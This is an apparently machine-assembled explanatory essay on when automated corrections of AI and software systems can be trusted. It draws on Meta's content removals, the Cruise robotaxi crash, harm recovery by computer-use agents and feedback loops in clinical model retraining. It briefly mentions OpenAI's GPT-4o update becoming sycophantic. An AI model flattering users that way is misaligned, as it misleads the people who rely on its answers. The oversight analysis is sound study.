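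Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a power that American lawmakers are still debating. It is uncertain whether this power covers a model that a company has only used internally. According to The Next Web, nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used the power, because its AI Office doesn't publish that information.

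### Repairing harm after an agent has acted

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has done. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Shutting down the agent may not cancel the payment, and stopping it from changing customer records doesn't correct those it has already changed. The article sensibly recommends that staff check unfinished transactions and scheduled work before restarting the system.

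*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an agent could do some of the repair itself. The paper defines harm recovery as moving a computer system from a harmful state to a safe one in the way people would prefer. In its main example, an agent installs what looks like a routine update, and the computer becomes part of a network that attacks other machines. The agent could disconnect the computer, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. All three may end in a safe state, but they differ in speed, thoroughness and side effects.

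In their formula, the agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

E[R(τ)], subject to s_T ∈ S_safe

where τ is the sequence of recovery steps, R is how highly people would rate it, and s_T is the state in which it ends. Safety is thus a limit, and people's other preferences only decide among the plans that meet it.

To learn those preferences, the researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. They identified eight qualities of a plan from the answers, including speed, focus, side harms, communication and respect for the user's choices. They then collected 1,130 comparisons of plans for invented incidents. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. Communication and respect for the user's choices mattered more in incidents involving mental health support.

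The researchers used these comparisons to train a model that ranks an agent's possible recovery plans. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on real computer systems, such as restoring files and removing malicious programs. On the Elo rating scale used in chess, human judges rated agents with the ranking model 120 points above the same agents without it, which means judges would prefer the ranking model's recovery about 67% of the time. Agents with the ranking model also rated 45 points above agents that used a written list of the eight qualities, which corresponds to a preference of about 56%. Learning from people's choices therefore helped, but only slightly more than the written list.

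People also disagreed a lot about what a good recovery is. When two people judged the same pair of plans, their agreement (kappa) was 0.15, far below the 0.61 among the people who labelled chatbot messages for Moore and colleagues. A ranking model trained on such judgements reflects an average that many users would not share. The judges were also bystanders, and someone whose private data an agent had leaked might care less about speed and more about preventing another leak.

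Li and colleagues assume that something else has detected the harm before the agent starts to repair it. Their safe state also covers only the computer. An agent that wrongly stopped a claimant's payments could restart them and send the arrears, but no file it could check would show the interest the claimant paid on a loan in the meantime.

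## Whether automated correction can be trusted

An automated correction takes effect before anyone has asked whether it is a mistake. The argument for allowing this has five premises:

1. The measure rises when harm rises and falls when harm falls.
2. Alarms are right often enough.
3. The correction reduces the harm.
4. Waiting for a person's approval would cost more than the mistakes that person would prevent.
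5. Nobody with a stake in the result can bend the measure or the threshold.

A person who approves corrections also needs a good measure and a remedy that works, but automated correction needs better measures and safer remedies. A person may notice that a data feed has broken or that the usual remedy doesn't fit the case, while software acts on the number it receives.

### Does the measure track the harm?

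In the hypothetical hospital ward, preventing 30 cases cut the warning model's positive predictive value from 50% to 20%. Software that switched off any warning model with a low positive predictive value would have switched this one off.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon measured this effect in simulations where the model's true performance stayed the same. When the model's alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was wrong by about 40% and its measured positive predictive value by about 65%.

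They also derive a correction:

true value = observed value − CE / P(A)

CE is the change the model caused in the share of all patients who have the bad outcome, and P(A) is the share of patients it flags. In the invented ward, the model cut cases from 9.5% of patients to 6.5%, so CE is −3 percentage points. It flagged 10% of patients, so P(A) is 10%. The true positive predictive value is therefore 20% + 30% = 50%, which is the correct value.

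The hospital can't observe the 9.5% while the model is running. It has to estimate CE from how many extra patients get treatment and how well the treatment works. If it assumed that treatment prevented 45 cases among the 100 high-risk patients instead of 30, it would put the true value at 65% and could overlook a real decline. The method also assumes that the model influences clinicians only through its alerts. It is therefore useful to a reviewer who can question these assumptions, but a weak basis for an automatic shutdown.

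### How many alarms are true?

Suppose harm rises in 1% of weeks, and a monitor detects 90% of these rises but gives a false alarm in 5% of the other weeks. In 10,000 weeks there are 100 real rises, and 90 of them set off an alarm. The other 9,900 weeks produce 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are true.

| Situation | Chance of a real rise | Detection | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
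|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Ordinary week, stricter alarm | 1% | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| Ordinary week, two independent monitors must agree | 1% | 81% | 0.25% | 77% |
| Week after an update, if one update in five raises harm | 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% |

The last row supports automatic rollback soon after a release, because the same alarm is much more likely to be real when something has just changed. Requiring two monitors to agree also helps a great deal, but only if they fail for different reasons. If both use the same broken data feed, they will raise the same false alarm.

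Whether 15% is enough depends on the correction the alarm triggers. There are 5.5 false alarms for every true one, so an automated correction is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 5.5 times as much harm when the alarm is true as it causes when the alarm is false.

When an alarm goes off, the benefits office's software could send every claim flagged over the next week to staff for review before any payment stops. The original tool flags 440 claims a week, so at half an hour per claim and £25 an hour, the reviews would cost £5,500. Suppose a real fault wrongly stops 70 extra payments a week, as the update did among disabled claimants, and each costs £1,500. The reviews would then prevent £105,000 of harm, about 19 times their cost, so the office should let the software order them.

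By contrast, even an alarm that was right half the time would not be good enough to justify stopping all suspensions for a week. On the earlier figures, the original tool catches £480,000 of fraud a week and does £300,000 of harm, so a needless stop would lose £180,000, which is more than the £105,000 that a justified stop would save.

Small corrections can also do damage if software makes them too often. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025), a paper on medical models that change during use, warns that models and thresholds can respond to random noise if they adapt too early or too often. If the benefits office's software raised the decision threshold after every week with more than 20 wrongful suspensions of disabled claimants, it would react to chance in 44% of weeks, and each unneeded increase would let more fraud through.

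### Meta's automated removals

Meta's software removes posts from Facebook and Instagram without a person approving each removal. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one to two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks.

In January 2025, Meta announced that its software would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and would rely more on users' reports for milder ones. It raised the thresholds at which its systems remove content, required several layers of review in some cases, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes so it could work on them. By the end of March, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than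 75%.

Some of this reduction probably came from removing less content, since halving removals at the same error rate also halves the number of mistakes. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025.

Precision, the share of removals that are correct, avoids this problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). One to two mistakes in ten corresponds to a precision of 80% to 90%, so Facebook may have improved by 1 to 11 percentage points, if the figures are comparable. Meta also says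 it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content, but people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

Some kinds of rule-breaking content also became more common. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Violent and graphic content rose much more over the following year.

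| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | Rose again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures, which affected labelling |
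| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | "Real world events" |

The measured share roughly tripled while Meta was making its systems more cautious. The increase can't all be attributed to the higher thresholds, because Meta also changed how it labels the sampled posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes an earlier rise in the measured share of violent content to better training of labellers. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, which makes the 2026 figures harder to compare with earlier ones.

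Still, Meta attributed the rise in spring 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and it had no obvious reason to say so if it weren't true. The higher thresholds probably let through some additional violent content. Meta could have measured how much by keeping the old thresholds for a random share of posts, or by having its newly trained reviewers relabel a sample from 2024.

The digital rights group SMEX objects to Meta's greater reliance on users' reports, because people judge content differently and use reporting tools inconsistently. The objection is fair. Raising the threshold for removal spares more innocent posts but misses more violations. A better classifier can reduce both mistakes, and Meta's more recent results suggest that it didn't have to choose between them. After Meta deployed large language models to detect nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, such content fell from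 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in spring 2026, without a drop in overall precision. But if the models Meta uses to measure violations miss the same posts as the models that remove them, these figures overstate the fall.

Automation can also repeat a single error across many cases. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. Meta can usually restore a wrongly removed post, but losing an account can destroy a person's livelihood. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

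Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the accounts in question. Even if the new tools are better on average, an appeal helps only if the reviewer can recognize what the first decision got wrong. If 10 of every 100 bans are mistaken, an appeals process that corrects 90% of those mistakes leaves one person wrongly banned, while one that repeats 80% of them leaves eight. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, called in *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* for human review in edge cases and for companies to tell users when automation played a part. Meanwhile, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would cut back on contractors who review posts.

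### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed what followed from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
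| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to a spinning wheel and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The software correctly detected a collision but misidentified its type, so it carried out the response meant for a different kind of crash. It pulled out of traffic to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. That manoeuvre is reasonable after a light side impact, but it was a terrible choice with a person under the car.

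A better rule would have weighed the risk of dragging someone against the harm of blocking a lane. If dragging someone is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should move on its own only when the chance that somebody is underneath is below about one in 100,000. The car had just braked for an object that its software treated as a possible pedestrian or cyclist, so there was no basis for assuming the risk was that low. Koopman suggests that complaints about stranded robotaxis may have encouraged the design, and recommends that the cars wait briefly for remote staff after a collision.

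Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and remedied the bad automated correction mostly by making the car do less. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the company stated that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

The crash also involved an automatic stop that worked. The pedestrian's body kept one wheel from gripping the road, and software that monitors such faults stopped the car without recognizing that anyone was there. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software didn't have to identify the cause correctly, because stopping is the right response to almost anything that keeps a slow-moving car from moving properly.

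### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

Retraining can make a model worse when its warnings have changed the outcomes it learns from. In the invented ward, each of 100 high-risk patients has a 50% risk of dangerously low blood pressure without a warning and a 20% risk with one. Suppose staff get a warning when the predicted risk is at least 30%, and software retrains the model each year on the previous year's records.

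| Year | Predicted risk | Warnings? | Cases among 100 high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 50 |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | 20 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 50 |

Each version of the model fits its training data perfectly, but every second year the ward loses the warnings and 30 more patients come to harm. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this kind of problem, using the example of a model that predicts emergency admissions and is replaced every January.

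The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites research in which retraining on the full history worked better than updating on recent data alone. In the ward, retraining on the full history would postpone the problem. With a model trained on every year of data since just before deployment, the warnings would continue until year 4, when the model's estimate would fall to 27.5%.

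Further retraining doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) studies how models reach a stable point, where a model still fits best after its own use has changed the data. Getting there may require repeated retraining, but each round passes estimation errors to the next. The invented ward has no stable point, because a forecast of 50% leads to an actual rate of 20%, and a forecast of 20% leads to a rate of 50%. A stable point can also be harmful. The hypothetical cancer centre would reach one after a single retraining, with a model that correctly predicted early deaths among the patients the centre had stopped treating.

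Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated such effects with the records of 130,000 patients. In one experiment, they divided intensive care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict deaths, and assumed that doctors who acted on it prevented some of the deaths it had correctly predicted. They then retrained it on the altered records and repeated the process, setting each version's threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

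When only 5% of those deaths were prevented, one retraining lowered the model's AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and its specificity, here the share of survivors whom the model correctly does not flag, from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 1,000 survivors, false warnings would rise from 560 to 730. Leaving out patients whose care a prediction had influenced, or recording that influence as an extra input, recovered only part of the lost performance.

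Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly called low-risk would die because staff neglected them, which probably contributed a good deal to these results. If 100 of 1,000 patients would normally die, the model would save about 4 or 5 people, but neglect would kill about 4. These extra deaths are hard to predict, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more patients. The researchers report that retraining impairs a model even without neglect, but the loss of specificity at the lowest level of use may be smaller than in the headline figures.

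One model can also make the data less useful for another. When warnings from a model for predicting kidney injury prevented some later deaths, the specificity of a new model for predicting death fell from 0.63 to 0.58 if 5% of the warnings were effective, and to 0.54 if half were. In a third experiment, two models ran at once, and acting on one model's prediction could make the other's out of date. This had little effect when doctors acted on a tenth of the correct warnings, but when they acted on three-quarters, the share of kidney predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 45% to 33%.

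The study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a loss of 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining, and of 8% to 15% for the new mortality model. These results come from simulations, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. Fybish and Susnjak point out that feedback effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time, so a hospital might not notice them early.

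The most direct remedy is again to withhold the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients, this time to get training data that the model has not influenced. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that a safe update needs current data on patients whose doctors did not see the score. If the ward withheld warnings from a random 5% of patients, about five high-risk patients a year would go without them, and one or two would have an avoidable drop in blood pressure, far fewer than the 30 extra cases in a year without any warnings. But five patients are too few to estimate a risk, so several hospitals would have to pool their data.

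Retraining works much better when a prediction doesn't change the outcome. A simulation in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* used real records to forecast how many children in an emergency department would need a bed. In 2024, the daily bed error was 10.6 without retraining and 1.78 with weekly retraining. Over the whole period, monthly retraining did almost as well as weekly. In another hospital simulation, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every six months raised AUC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months didn't improve it further. Preparing a bed doesn't change whether a child needs it, so a hospital could reasonably automate this kind of retraining.

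Testing each new version of a model before release adds protection. *AEGIS* describes a system that runs this test on a fixed set of patients, rejects versions below a safety floor, and sends doubtful ones to clinicians. In its sepsis demonstration, the floor was a sensitivity of 65%, and clinical review applied below 66%. If 300 of the 4,067 test patients had sepsis, a difference of only three detected cases would separate rejection from a pass on sensitivity, so the band for human review seems much too narrow. These thresholds were used to test the procedure and are not a recommendation for hospitals. A fixed test set has the advantage that the model's later use can't alter it, but over time it will resemble current patients less.

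### What waiting for a person costs

People can be slow to recognize a problem. OpenAI's staff took a weekend to recognize that the GPT-4o update was sycophantic. Cruise's response team classified the crash as minor after 20 minutes and as major only after two hours. No one stated clearly in the team's discussion that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, although remote contractors had seen it happen.

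Sometimes nobody responds to an alarm. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. If a monitor detected 90% of real rises in harm and staff looked at a random 13% of its alarms, they would see about 12% of the rises. False alarms are a major reason people stop looking, so a monitor that raises many of them weakens human oversight as well as automated correction. *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that people who do look may also defer to the software when their own judgement was right.

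Human involvement can work well with better alerts. TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins that nurses and doctors helped design, was associated with fewer deaths and earlier antibiotics in a prospective study at several hospitals. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review, suggests that the benefit may depend heavily on clinicians confirming alerts promptly. The two sepsis systems differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show that any one feature made the difference. But the comparison is evidence against treating human approval as a formality that only causes delay.

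The decision can be written as an inequality. Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, h the harm that a real fault does per day, r the share of that harm that the correction prevents, T the number of days until a person would decide, and c the cost of a needless correction. If the person always decides correctly, software should act first when

p × r × h × T > (1 − p) × c

The left side is the harm that acting early prevents, and the right side is the expected cost of acting needlessly. In the benefits office, the fault does £105,000 of harm a week, or £15,000 a day. With p at 15%, r at 1 and c at £5,500, the software should send claims to staff without waiting for a manager's approval if the manager would take more than two days to answer. If the staff reviews caught only half the wrongful suspensions, the limit would be four days. If the software stopped all suspensions instead, c would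 be £180,000 and the limit would be 66 days, so the office should ask a manager first.

If a correction adds to the harm, r is negative, and automating it is not justified however long a person would take to approve it. The Cruise car had this problem, and no improvement to its alarm would have solved it. Waiting for approval is less attractive than the formula implies if the reviewer sometimes rejects true alarms, and it only adds delay if the reviewer approves everything.

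The same reasoning gives different answers for different corrections:

| Correction | Who should act first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brake for an object in the road | Software | A second's delay can kill, and a needless stop usually costs little |
| Move a car after it has hit something | A person | Waiting blocks a lane, but moving can crush someone |
| Roll back an update released this week | Software, if the old version is still fit for use | Alarms soon after an update are more likely to be true |
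| Hide a post | Software, with an appeal | Many people may see it before a reviewer does, and the platform can restore it |
| Delete an account | A person | Suspending the account already stops the harm |
| Retrain a model that forecasts bed numbers | Software, with a release test | The forecast hardly affects the outcome |
| Retrain a model that prevents what it predicts | A person, with hold-out data | The new model may remove the warnings that were helping |

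Whether to trust automated correction can change within a single incident. A self-driving car should brake without waiting for human approval, but it should need approval before it moves again. OpenAI's timed pause for AI agents follows the same logic.

### Who can bend the measure or the threshold?

The formula is reliable only if whoever supplies the numbers is honest. A company that dislikes corrections can exaggerate the harm of needless ones. Meta requires 95% certainty before it bans an advertiser as a scammer, while about 9% of the content it removes from Facebook has broken no rule. A ban does more damage than removing a post, so some difference in standards makes sense, but advertisers also bring in revenue that most users' posts don't.

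One advantage of automated correction is that a rule written before an incident is harder to argue with than a manager's judgement on the day. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in a crash, the company kept its fleet running, and its chief executive called the event extremely rare. More than 100 people at Cruise, including him, knew about the dragging by the time the company spoke to regulators and the press, but its first written report to NHTSA left it out. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* reports that outside lawyers blamed poor leadership and found no intent to mislead. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash.

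An automatic rule could have paused Cruise's fleet on the night of the crash, if it applied to any serious injury to a pedestrian. But if the rule had used Cruise's own severity rating, it would not have triggered for two hours, because the crash was rated minor until then. A trigger that staff can't downgrade, such as an ambulance being called to one of the cars, would have been better.

Outsiders can also exploit automated correction. The Next Web reported that Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her Meta accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. An attacker who can make an account appear to break the rules can get the platform to punish its owner, and the attack is more effective if the ban is quick and final. This is another reason to let software suspend an account but leave deletion to a person.

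Operators can make the other kind of manipulation harder by letting someone else draw and label the sample, publishing every change to a threshold or labelling rule, and sending serious alarms to a regulator and their own managers at the same time. Meta has taken a useful step by publishing the precision of its removals, but it still decides which of them were correct.
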